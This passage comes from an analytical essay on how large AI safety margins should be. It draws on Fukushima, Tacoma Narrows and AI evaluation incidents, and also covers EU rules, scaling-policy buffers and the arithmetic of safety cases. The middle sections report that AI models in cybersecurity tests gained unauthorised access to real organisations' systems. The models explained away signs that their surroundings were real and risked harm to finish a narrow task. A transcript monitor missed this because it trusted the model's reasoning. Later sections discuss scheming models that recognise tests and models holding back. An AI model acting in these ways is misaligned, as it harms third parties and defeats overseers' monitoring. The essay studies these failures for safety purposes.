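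This could happen at each step of the procedure he describes. Drawing a system boundary assumes that the designer can say where the system stops. For an AI agent that writes its own notes, starts copies of itself and hires a person online, deciding that takes theory as well as record-keeping. Stating an operational design domain assumes that the environment stays roughly as described, but an agent acts to change its environment. Anthropic gives the extreme case of an AI system that could manipulate its successors' training and the evidence about their safety. Safety engineers also usually focus on intended use and set aside adversarial use. A deceptive model would fit neither category, since it could be both the product and the adversary.

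*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also from York, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same methods. It argues that AI researchers have borrowed too little from safety engineering and that many of its techniques will probably transfer, though quantitative methods may not work well for such uncertain systems. The two positions are partly compatible. A company can benefit from a hazard log, a running list of known dangers and who is dealing with them, without a theory of agents, but it is much more likely to need one to support a numerical claim that a model won't deceive its developers.

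The best reply to Long is that engineers have often managed without the underlying science. Builders put up sound bridges long before anyone understood why steel is strong, and the committees that write structural codes still calibrate safety factors to structures that have stood for decades. But calibration needs a long record of similar structures, and it also needs failures that people can survive and learn from. Good behaviour in weaker models may be weak evidence of how a stronger one will behave, particularly if the stronger one is the first that can detect when it is being tested.

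Westover reaches a similar conclusion on practical grounds. He argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects that cases for such models will rest on unprincipled judgements, and that companies under commercial pressure will get them approved anyway. His prediction about approval depends on how institutions behave and could turn out wrong. His claim about theory is harder to dismiss, since even the debate sketch depends on research that nobody had done when it appeared. Developers can still write useful cases for models that clearly lack a dangerous ability, but Astra shows that they may already be losing this option for hacking.

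## How do assumed worst cases fail in practice?

An assumed worst case can fail in three ways. It can underestimate the size of an event it includes, as with the tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. It can leave out a whole kind of event, as with wind at the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. It can also rest on a false statement about the system's surroundings, as with the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests of AI models. More margin could have saved the plant, but it would have helped the bridge little and the tests not at all.

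### The Fukushima tsunami

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast. A tsunami about 15 metres high then flooded the site and knocked out most of the emergency power and the seawater cooling, and three reactors melted down. The plant's design basis, the set of events it was officially required to withstand, included a tsunami, but its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had assumed a much smaller one.

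| When | Tsunami height | Source of the figure | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | 3.1 m | A 1960 tsunami from Chile, as recorded at a port in the same prefecture | Designed the plant for it, with government approval |
| 2002–2009 | 5.4 to 6.1 m | TEPCO's calculations, by a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | Raised some pump motors |
| 2008 | 15.7 m | TEPCO's trial calculation, from a government body's earthquake forecast | Asked the Society to review the forecast |
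| 11 March 2011 | About 15 m | The actual wave | |

TEPCO acknowledged in a 2013 review of the accident that the original figure was simply the height of the highest tsunami on record. The International Atomic Energy Agency explains in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) that engineers at the time commonly took the largest recorded earthquake, made it stronger and assumed that it struck as close to the site as possible. The earthquake assessment for the plant's first two reactors left out this step.

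The 2002 method nearly doubled the assumed tsunami height but kept the most important assumption. Its standard model still included no tsunami-causing earthquake in the part of the Japan Trench off Fukushima, because there was no historical record of one there. That July, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion disagreed. According to TEPCO's summary, it held that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench.

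Seismologists were split over whether earthquakes repeat past patterns. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the Japanese government inquiry's final report, describes a widely held belief that they do, and so that what hadn't happened before wouldn't happen in future. Records for the sea off Fukushima went back about four centuries. By the 3/n rule, 400 years without an event rule out only rates above about one event every 130 years. After the disaster, the Headquarters estimated that earthquakes like the one in 2011 recur about every 600 years on average. If they strike at random, a 400-year record has roughly an even chance of containing none.

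Between 2003 and 2006 a government panel on disaster planning also considered the forecast. Many members wanted to include earthquakes in areas with no record of them, but the panel left out the one in the forecast. Its secretariat later explained that including an earthquake creates a legal duty to plan for it, which requires persuasive grounds, and that the Headquarters hadn't supplied a specific model of the fault. That standard may be reasonable for imposing costs on coastal towns, but it is a poor one for deciding which earthquakes a nuclear plant's operator can ignore.

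TEPCO tested the forecast. Japan's Association for the Study of Failure (失敗学会) dates the 15.7-metre result to March 2008, although it could not identify the original document. The IAEA gives the height as around 15 metres, enough to flood the main buildings. According to TEPCO's own timeline, the company then asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review how the method modelled tsunami sources. The review was still in progress when the tsunami struck. TEPCO had taken no interim measures, and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had not required any.

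Using the Society's probabilistic method, TEPCO put the chance of a tsunami above the design height at about one in 10,000 per year, which supported its position. The method allowed for both sides of the seismologists' dispute, so the result depended on the weight given to each. The Headquarters had estimated a 20% chance of a large earthquake somewhere along the trench within 30 years. If a quarter of such earthquakes would strike where they could flood the plant, and the forecast had an even chance of being right, the risk was about one in 1,200 per year, roughly eight times TEPCO's figure. This estimate is crude, but it would have justified spending money on protection while the experts argued.

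The Japanese parliament's inquiry, NAIIC, called the Fukushima accident a man-made disaster that people could and should have foreseen. In 2008, three years before the accident, TEPCO had calculated a wave of about the right height. The best defence of TEPCO is that hardly anyone expected a magnitude 9.0 earthquake there. Some scientists now think the tsunami combined two types that they had previously studied separately, so the calculation was about right partly by luck. But watertight doors keep water out whichever earthquake caused the wave.

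### How much margin would have been enough?

The shaking that day also exceeded what the designers had assumed, but the IAEA found no sign that it caused notable damage to safety equipment. The plant had generous margins against earthquakes but not against floods. The two hazards also cause damage differently. A steel frame under slightly too much load will often bend before it breaks, while a generator in a basement goes from unaffected to useless once a wave is high enough to come in through the door.

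A fixed safety factor is a poor substitute for estimating how large the event could be, and the usual factors would not have covered the difference. Multiplying 6.1 metres by the aircraft factor of 1.5 gives 9.2 metres, and doubling it gives 12.2. TEPCO needed a factor of about 2.5 on its latest figure and nearly 5 on its original one.

The Onagawa nuclear plant, further north on the same coast as Fukushima, shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had also first assumed a tsunami of about 3 metres, but it built the plant 14.8 metres above sea level. The main buildings at Fukushima's first four reactors stood at about 10 metres. Onagawa's higher ground made up for an original worst case that was no better than Fukushima's. The earthquake lowered the land at Onagawa by about a metre and the tsunami there reached about 13 metres, so less than a metre of margin remained, and a slightly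 larger wave could have made the same decision look inadequate.

Tsunamis were already on the list of hazards at Fukushima, so a longer list wouldn't have helped. Checking the assumption about the trench could have helped, but TEPCO did so and then waited for agreement about the answer. It had no rule for what to do in the meantime. It could have moved some emergency equipment uphill or into watertight rooms without settling the dispute.

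### The wind at Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened in July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Its designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push. That push grows with the square of the wind speed, so a 42-mile-per-hour wind pushes only about 18% as hard as a 100-mile-per-hour one. A federal board of engineers, including Othmar Ammann and Theodore von Kármán, concluded that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered for such bridges.

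The bridge failed because the wind's force changed as the deck moved. A simple model of the twisting is

inertia × acceleration = M − k × (angle of twist) − (c − a) × (speed of twisting).

M is the steady twisting force from the wind, and k is the deck's stiffness. The damping, c, measures how quickly friction in the structure takes energy out of the motion. The wind also pushes the deck in the direction it is already turning, and a measures the strength of this push, which grows with the wind speed. If a is smaller than c, any twisting dies away. Once a exceeds c, each swing is larger than the last, which engineers call flutter.

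A larger safety factor on the static load multiplies M, which only changes the average angle around which the deck swings. Whether the swings grow depends on c and a. Extra strength would also have bought very little time. If the deck twists 12 times a minute and each swing is 5% larger than the one before, the motion doubles in about 70 seconds. A deck that could survive twice as much twisting would therefore last about 70 seconds longer. (The 5% is invented, and in reality growing swings can level off.)

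A higher static load requirement might have led the designer to make the deck stiffer by accident, and a stiffer deck usually flutters only at higher wind speeds. But the designer could also have met that requirement by adding sideways strength and left the deck nearly as easy to twist. The engineers of the replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, changed the deck's shape. They used deep, open trusses instead of solid girders, left gaps in the roadway for air to pass through, and tested models in a wind tunnel.

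A better search for hazards would have helped most in cases like the Tacoma bridge. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including one at Wheeling, on the Ohio River, in 1854. The Tacoma deck also rose and fell in the wind from the start, so visibly that people nicknamed the bridge Galloping Gertie. This motion showed that the static model, which treated wind as a steady push, was incomplete. Frederick Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, was already testing models of the bridge and proposed changes to the deck a few days before it fell, too late to save it.

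Such a search can find hazards that damaged similar systems or that somebody can reproduce in a model. Finding those would have been enough here, although the search can't guarantee a complete list.

### Anthropic's unsealed tests

In a common cybersecurity test, an AI model tries to retrieve secret information from another machine in a fictional scenario. Anthropic runs these tests without the safeguards on its public models to measure what the model can do. Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained.

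In four incidents, the instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner had left a connection open. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during runs that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of that month hadn't noticed anything.

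It isn't obvious what more margin would mean here. Stronger barriers around the test wouldn't have helped, because the models went through an opening that was already there. Searching for hazards wouldn't have added much either, since everyone involved understood why such a test should be offline. Someone needed to check before each run whether the machine could reach the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic asks its partners to do this before every evaluation.

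The company also now recommends the wording "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left a connection open, the first is still a valid instruction, but the second is a false claim, and a model that finds this out has to guess what else is false.

Configuration checks also have limits. In a separate incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. That environment might have passed a test for open connections.

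### A second assumption, about the models

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had been told that their surroundings were simulated. It revised this judgement in September. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* finds that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and were willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task.

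The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed other copies of the model individual pieces of what the original had seen, without the task history, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When researchers reran the incident with clearer signs that it was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

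The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic hasn't yet investigated it in the same depth.

The false statement about the network exposed a gap in Anthropic's pre-release tests, which had never combined mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real with a task that had no permitted solution. This omission is closer to Tacoma Narrows than to Fukushima. Checking the network connection would have prevented the incidents but would not have revealed the gap.

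Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The improvement is encouraging, but the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Their behavior on a real network is therefore hard to predict.

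Even the search for incidents relied on a false assumption. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 transcripts, which it believed covered every test with possible internet access, and found three incidents. It had missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

### Protection that doesn't need the set to be right

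Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired a Japanese committee on nuclear safety goals, told the government inquiry that whatever worst case someone proposes, somebody else can think of a worse one. He proposed setting a target probability at which designers can stop. A target helps designers decide how much protection to build in, but it doesn't address what happens when the probability estimate is wrong.

Nuclear engineers address that with defence in depth, which means providing several independent levels of protection so that one can compensate when another fails. The IAEA describes five:

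1. Sound design and maintenance prevent faults.
2. Monitoring and control systems catch faults before they become accidents.
3. Safety systems control the accidents that the design basis includes.
4. Equipment and procedures limit damage when an accident goes beyond the design basis.
5. Emergency services protect people if radioactive material escapes.

The fourth and fifth levels assume the design basis may be wrong. Planners at these levels can ask what to do if all power fails for any reason, instead of how high a wave could be. TEPCO missed a chance to think this way after a flood cut power at the Le Blayais plant in France in 1999. In its 2013 review, TEPCO wrote that it had studied only the cause of the flood, satisfied itself that Japanese plants had allowed for severe tsunamis, and overlooked how easily flooding could knock out every source of power.

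Measures against one unexpected event can also help with another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US nuclear regulator ordered plants to prepare for severe damage from terrorism. TEPCO found that the required actions were very similar to those its staff later improvised at Fukushima, where they pumped in water from fire engines and used temporary batteries to operate instruments and valves. It concluded that preparing these measures in advance might have slowed the accident, but the US had kept the details of the order secret.

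Plans for a worst case also rest on assumptions. A plan for losing all power, for example, has to work without power at every step. At Fukushima, fire engines could inject water into a reactor only after operators had lowered the pressure inside it, and the valves for doing that needed power or compressed air.

Anthropic's new real-time monitor applies the same idea to AI tests. It blocks the action and ends the run if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. This doesn't depend on why the connection exists, so the monitor could help with both a misconfiguration and an unknown flaw. The company says it had previously relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment.

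### When one cause defeats several layers

Extra layers help most when they fail independently. If each of three independent layers fails one time in 100, all three fail one time in a million. If there is also a one in 10,000 chance of an event that disables all three, the total risk rises to about 101 in a million, nearly all of it from that event. Adding a fourth layer that the same event disables would reduce the total only to about 100 in a million.

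At Fukushima the flood was such an event. It disabled equipment on the first three levels at once, and without power and instruments, operators could not use much of the fourth. The earthquake and tsunami also made it hard to activate the emergency response centre 5 kilometres away, and radiation forced staff to evacuate it within days. An IAEA mission in 2011 concluded that the plant's defence in depth against tsunamis was insufficient.

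One emergency generator at Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 6 survived and kept Units 5 and 6 cool. It was cooled by air, so it didn't need the seawater system that the tsunami had destroyed. Another seawater-cooled generator in the same basement as the others might not have helped. Engineers therefore vary the designs, power supplies and locations of backup equipment as well as adding spares.

AI safeguards can share a cause in a less visible way. Anthropic tested whether some of its existing safeguards would have caught the three incidents that it had studied in depth:

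| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity filters used on public models | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| A check on each action, used in its coding product | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
| A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Would have flagged it |

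The filters did best, but testers normally turn them off because they block the activity under test. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model's restraint failed because the model wrongly concluded that everything was simulated. The transcript monitor was supposed to catch that failure but missed it because it read the model's reasoning and treated the same conclusion as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions.

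Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor is only a partial solution, because the reasoning can also contain the best evidence of a problem. The monitor caught the research model's incident mainly because the model wrote down that it had caused harm. Running two monitors, one with the reasoning and one without, would make it harder for a single false belief to mislead both.

Failures at different companies can also share a cause. The same partner built the environments for all four Anthropic incidents, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* links one vendor to breaches at three AI laboratories. A laboratory that asks a second company to repeat a test gains little protection against configuration errors if both rent the same environment.

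## How large should an AI safety margin be?

No single safety margin suits every AI risk, and nobody has enough evidence to set one as firmly as engineers set theirs. A developer can still work out the minimum a margin must cover: how much a model's abilities could grow before the next assessment, how much testers may have missed, and how often safeguards may fail. Older fields have methods for parts of this, but their problems differ from those of frontier AI.

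| | Control engineering | Structures | Adversarial machine learning | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The machine's response, delays, wear | Loads and strengths | The attacker's changes to an input | The model's abilities and aims, its attackers, its safeguards |
| Data on it | Hardware tests, weakest at high frequencies | Weather records and material tests, thin at the extremes | Plenty of laboratory attacks, little on real attackers | Many test scores, little on severe harm |
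| Record of failures | Decades of flights | Decades of buildings and collapses | Many broken defences | Some incidents, few as severe as the harms in question |
| Stability over time | Slow change | Slow change | Attacks change with each defence | Large changes within months |
| Does it respond to the design? | Not on purpose | No | Yes | Yes, through attackers and perhaps the model |
| How people state the margin | Decibels and degrees | Factors on loads and strengths | A limit on each pixel, or hours of testing | Mostly a written argument |

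Writers of structural design codes set their target reliability index by calibrating it to past designs. This method transfers poorly to AI because developers have no comparable stock of old models and can't wait for a few catastrophes to find out which margins were too small. Calibration can still work for failures that are frequent and survivable, such as jailbreaks, and for errors in a company's own forecasts.

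Other engineering practices apply better to AI. Flight-control engineers require more margin at frequencies where their models are poor, and an AI developer can likewise stay further from a threshold where its tests are weak. Structural engineers use a separate factor for each source of uncertainty, so they know which one to change when new evidence arrives. For the camera on its rail, a margin in seconds was more useful than one in degrees because the danger was a delay. For AI abilities that grow quickly, it is probably most useful to measure the margin in months.

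### What the EU asks for

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for AI companies to comply with the AI Act. Its rules on severe risks are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose drafters expected them to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Measure 4.1 requires each signatory to define measurable tiers of model capability for each major risk, with at least one tier beyond the model's current abilities. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin in that decision.

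The margin has to be "appropriate" and account for three things that could go wrong. The source of the risk may change, for instance if the model improves after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong because of weak elicitation, meaning that testers didn't bring out the model's full capabilities. And people may bypass the safeguards or switch them off.

Measure 4.1 gives no figure for the margin and no method for combining the three allowances. A single figure would be hard to defend for risks as different as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the word "appropriate" lets each company judge its own margin. The measure's most useful suggestion may be to consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company that has assessed ten models could compare each assessment with what users later got the model to do. The ten errors would be a small sample, but still a better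 basis for a margin than a round number.

Signatories report their margins to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risk, details of the margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. To meet that last requirement, a company has to state where its uncertainty set ends. The AI Office gets the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it sends an interim version that already includes the margins. Companies may send the report through a secure channel instead of a public link, so outsiders won't necessarily see the figures.

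### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic once had a numerical margin. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power needed to reach a model's performance without any improvement in training techniques. If better techniques make a model perform as though it had four times the computing power, its effective compute has risen fourfold.

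Under its policy, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It would aim for the tests to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. This sixfold buffer had to be larger than the fourfold testing interval so that training could continue safely during testing. If the tests gave a warning and the necessary protections weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

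How long such a buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. With effective compute growing by a factor g each year, a buffer of size B lasts

12 × ln(B) / ln(g) months.

In version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, Anthropic illustrates ordinary progress with a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms in a year, so g is 9. At twice that rate, two years' growth happens in one, so g is 9 × 9, or 81.

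| Factor | What it covers | Months at ninefold yearly growth | Months at twice that rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The interval between tests | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 6 | The whole buffer | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 | The part left for the tests themselves | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The last row covers a model that only just avoids the alarm at one test and then grows fourfold before the next. It has used up 4 of the 6, and a factor of 1.5 is left while the testers work. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic hoped to finish each round of testing and the decision that followed within about a month. At the faster pace, then, the old buffer would have been barely large enough. (These durations assume steady growth. A new training run can raise effective compute in a jump, while the 2023 policy also required tests every three months, which would often have come first.)

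Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, before the policy's complete rewrite in 2026. According to its changelog, the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict confidently exactly how large a buffer was needed. The company kept the fourfold trigger for testing, but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six because teams had been rushing to test often rather than carefully.

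Instead of applying the buffer, Anthropic had to show that a model was "sufficiently far" below each threshold, with the chief executive and a designated officer judging what was sufficient. If the company couldn't show this, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold. It included some headroom in case customers or thieves improved a model in the months after testing, but said the size of such effects was very difficult to estimate. The rewrite of February 2026 moved further towards general arguments. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, and neither the buffer nor the compute trigger remains.

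Anthropic was right that it couldn't justify the number six. The 2023 protocol's only reason for choosing six is that it is larger than four. Flight-control engineers had little more theory to support their 6-decibel margin, though they had a record of safe flights. Still, an outsider could have checked a factor of six, at least in principle, whereas no one can check "sufficiently far" without first agreeing on what it means. One compromise is the US Air Force's old rule, which let manufacturers derive their own margins as long as these were at least half the standard ones.

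The same arithmetic gives a rough minimum for the EU's margins. Signatories have to update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. In six months, effective compute grows threefold at the ordinary pace and ninefold at the doubled pace. If past tests also underestimated models' abilities by an average factor of two (an invented figure), the margin has to be at least 6 at the ordinary pace and 18 at the doubled pace. A company can use a smaller margin if it tests more often, and the Code requires an earlier update when a model's abilities change materially.

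### Working back from an acceptable risk

A developer can also start from the risk it is willing to accept and ask how strong the evidence for safety has to be. Suppose it thinks there is a 3% chance that a new model is scheming, and wants to reduce that to 0.25%. The odds of scheming are 3 to 97 now and have to fall to 1 to 399. Dividing one by the other gives

(3/97) × 399 ≈ 12.3.

The developer therefore needs evidence about 13 times as likely to come from an honest model as from a scheming one. If honest models always pass the final tests, a scheming model can pass at most one time in 13, so the tests have to catch more than 92% of schemers. That standard is hard to meet when a scheming model may recognise that it is being tested.

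The answer depends heavily on the developer's initial estimate of the probability of scheming. A developer who starts at 10% needs evidence of about 44 to 1, and one who starts at 20% needs 100 to 1. Well-informed people can disagree by that much, and the test results may never settle their disagreement.

Safeguards can reduce how strong the evidence needs to be. Evidence of only 4 to 1 would bring the 3% down to about 0.8%. If monitoring and other controls would also stop two out of three attempts to cause a catastrophe, the chance of a successful attempt is about a quarter of a percent. But the developer then has to defend two estimates, and the estimate of how many attempts the controls would stop has to hold for a model that is trying to defeat them.

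The target should specify whether it covers one company or the whole industry. If ten companies each accept a 0.25% risk, and the risks are independent, the public faces a total risk of about 2.5%. A limit that seems cautious for one company may therefore allow about ten times too much risk across the industry.

*Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, made an early proposal to build the margin into the risk thresholds. It tentatively suggested that companies set the threshold for Anthropic's third safety level, or its equivalent, two orders of magnitude below the threshold for the fourth. If the fourth level began at an annual risk of one in 10,000, the third would begin at one in a million. Both figures are for risk before any safeguards. The margin lasts only until the risk has grown a hundredfold, and a developer who can't measure the risk well won't know how much of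 the margin is left.

### Thresholds that companies could share

Margins are hard to compare when every company measures from a different line. In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, proposed common minimum thresholds, or "floors", which any company could exceed. For cyberattacks they start from expected harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

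They add this up over ten kinds of attack, once with AI help and once without, and the difference between the totals is the harm that AI adds. They then multiply that difference by a factor for how widely the developer releases the model, which is 1 for public access.

One estimate of the added harm from public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview is $67.9 billion a year. The same analysis uses a reference point of $1 billion, taken from a Californian law. To bring the harm down to that level, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be under public access, which would leave no margin. A tenfold margin would require about 0.15%.

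The estimate is rough. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose most of the inputs themselves. The total also scales with a figure of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime, when the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They count no benefit to defenders, although a model that finds security flaws can also help to fix them. The $1 billion in the law applies to a single incident, whereas their estimate is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

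Their conclusion about public access holds despite much of this. If better defences cancelled all the added harm from the low-skill attacks, about $18 billion in added harm would remain. Also using the lowest figure for worldwide cybercrime would reduce that to about $3.7 billion, still above the reference point. But they can't say whether access for vetted customers would be safe enough, because that depends on how well identity checks and monitoring work, and they found few measurements of either.

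The proposed cyber floor applies stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network with a fixed amount of computing. It doesn't use the dollar figures. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had completed it in none of 10. When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold and Anthropic had none, so only GPT-5.5 triggered safeguards under its maker's policy, even though Mythos Preview was more capable. A common floor would have triggered safeguards for both models.

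The statistical rule is weaker than it looks. Anterola and colleagues trigger the floor when the lower end of a confidence interval rises above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky attempt. But with the interval they use, a single success is enough to trigger it. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would have a 60% chance of failing all ten and not triggering the floor. After ten failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A rule with a safety margin would be based on that upper figure.

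Anterola and colleagues don't propose a working floor for biological weapons, because they found no test that covers the whole process, still distinguishes between the best models and has support beyond one company. They note that modern biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check the estimates against experience. This is still useful because it shows which measurements are missing. Some existing margins are very thin. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4.5 raised scores by a factor of 1.97, just below the warning level of 2 that the company had set beforehand. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so nobody can tell whether the true factor was above or below 2.

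For AI that speeds up AI research, they propose a floor of progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. They derive it by comparing two companies' thresholds. Anthropic's policy uses twice the normal rate for a year, which yields one extra year of progress. They read OpenAI's threshold as five times the normal rate for three months, which also yields one extra year, since (5 − 1) × 3/12 = 1. On an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models improved at 2.66 times their earlier rate in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, well short of five.

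Anterola and colleagues call this floor conservative, meaning that it is slow to register that a company has crossed it. In safety engineering, a conservative threshold is usually set to trigger early. At five times the ordinary pace, a sixfold buffer of effective compute would last about two months and run out before the three-month test could give a result. The floor may be a reasonable minimum that every company could accept, but a company that wants a margin has to act well before reaching it.

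### When caution piles up

Analysts often make each assumption cautious separately, which can make the combined margin far larger than anyone intended. Suppose a developer adds up five independent uncertain quantities, such as the gains in ability from five kinds of improvement. Each follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation. To be careful, the developer sets each at its 95th percentile, which is 1.645 standard deviations above its average.

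The five allowances add up to 8.22 times the standard deviation of a single quantity. But independent errors partly cancel, so the total's standard deviation is only √5, or 2.24, times that of a single quantity. The combined allowance is therefore 3.68 standard deviations above the total's average, and the real total exceeds that level about once in 8,500 cases. If the developer wanted to be wrong once in 20 cases, it could have set each quantity at its 77th percentile and used less than half the allowance.

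The size of the margin depends heavily on whether the five quantities are independent. If they all rise and fall together, the same allowance fails once in 20 cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it fails about once in 59. Five cautious assumptions can therefore produce an extreme margin or an ordinary one, and a reader needs to know how the quantities are related to tell which. AI improvements may well be related, since one better training method can raise many abilities at once.

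Doubts about the steps of an argument accumulate the other way. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies a fragment of a safety case that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks. All seven of its components had to be right, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%. A case with 70 such components would need more than 99.9% in each.

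When values are added together, a low one can offset a high one, but an argument that needs every claim to be true fails if one is false. A developer can therefore be both too cautious about the numbers in a safety case and too confident in its reasoning.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. But as with defence in depth, both can fail together if they share a mistake, such as the belief that the model tried its best in the tests.

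A developer can also make a weaker claim, which is easier to support. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the weaker claim that harm above a stated amount has at most a stated probability. They also distinguish the probability in a claim from confidence in the claim itself. For example, a forecaster who predicts sunshine may be right 19 times out of 20. A safety case should give both the probability and the confidence, because the chance that the argument is wrong can be much larger than the stated risk.

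Barrett and colleagues tried using a panel of language models in place of human experts to estimate such percentages, partly because other people could repeat the exercise. A repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and a panel of similar models could share the same error. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, and valued the attempt mostly because it improves the safety case.

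### The case for a large margin

The best argument for a large margin is that some AI harms may be irreversible. A committee can tighten a slightly lenient building code after a few roofs collapse, but a developer whose margin was too small to prevent a catastrophe may have no chance to correct it. Poor data make this worse, because the developer can't tell how close the model already is to the threshold. The EU's Code mentions the precautionary principle for the same reason.

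*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests setting thresholds well below the level of a human expert, for example halfway, especially for models whose weights anyone will be able to download, because a developer can't withdraw such a model later. It also suggests leaving safeguards out of the calculation for some risks, because users can often get round them.

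Raman and colleagues also suggest comparing the threshold with the upper end of a confidence interval instead of the average. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, which gives an average of 20% and an interval from about 3% to 56%. If the threshold were 50%, the model would pass on the average but not on the upper end. They would then have the developer collect a larger sample. With 20 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 13% and 29%. The developer could then pass without changing the model or the threshold, because part of the margin was needed only to make up for a small test. More attempts won't help if the model is holding back, so the part of the margin that covers that possibility has to stay.

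An AI safety margin can be too large. A threshold so low that any detectable increase in a model's ability crosses it would punish developers for running sensitive tests. They could stay under it by using less sensitive tests, which would be worse than setting a somewhat higher threshold.

### What a large margin costs

A safety margin can delay or restrict a model that would have helped people. The same abilities that worry biosecurity experts are useful for medicine, and restricting a model that finds security flaws may keep it from defenders as well as attackers. The EU's Code accordingly encourages safeguards that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities.

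A company might set the size of its safety margin by comparing the costs and benefits of delay. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening if the company releases its model today. Each month of further safety work halves that chance, and each month of delay costs $1 billion in lost benefits. The first month saves $5 billion in expected harm, the second $2.5 billion and the third $1.25 billion. The fourth would save only about $0.6 billion, so the company should release the model after three months.

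If the catastrophe would cost ten times as much, the best delay only doubles, to six months, because the early months of work remove most of the risk. If each month instead removed just 5% of the remaining risk, no delay would be worthwhile for a $1 trillion catastrophe, but the best delay for a $10 trillion one would be 32 months. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the right margin depends at least as much on what a company can achieve during a delay as on how bad the harm would be.

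Some people would reject the calculation because it puts a price on catastrophe. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, and allow trade-offs only for risks below that threshold. This avoids having to value a civilisation in dollars, but someone still has to set the threshold.

### Would pausing alone help?

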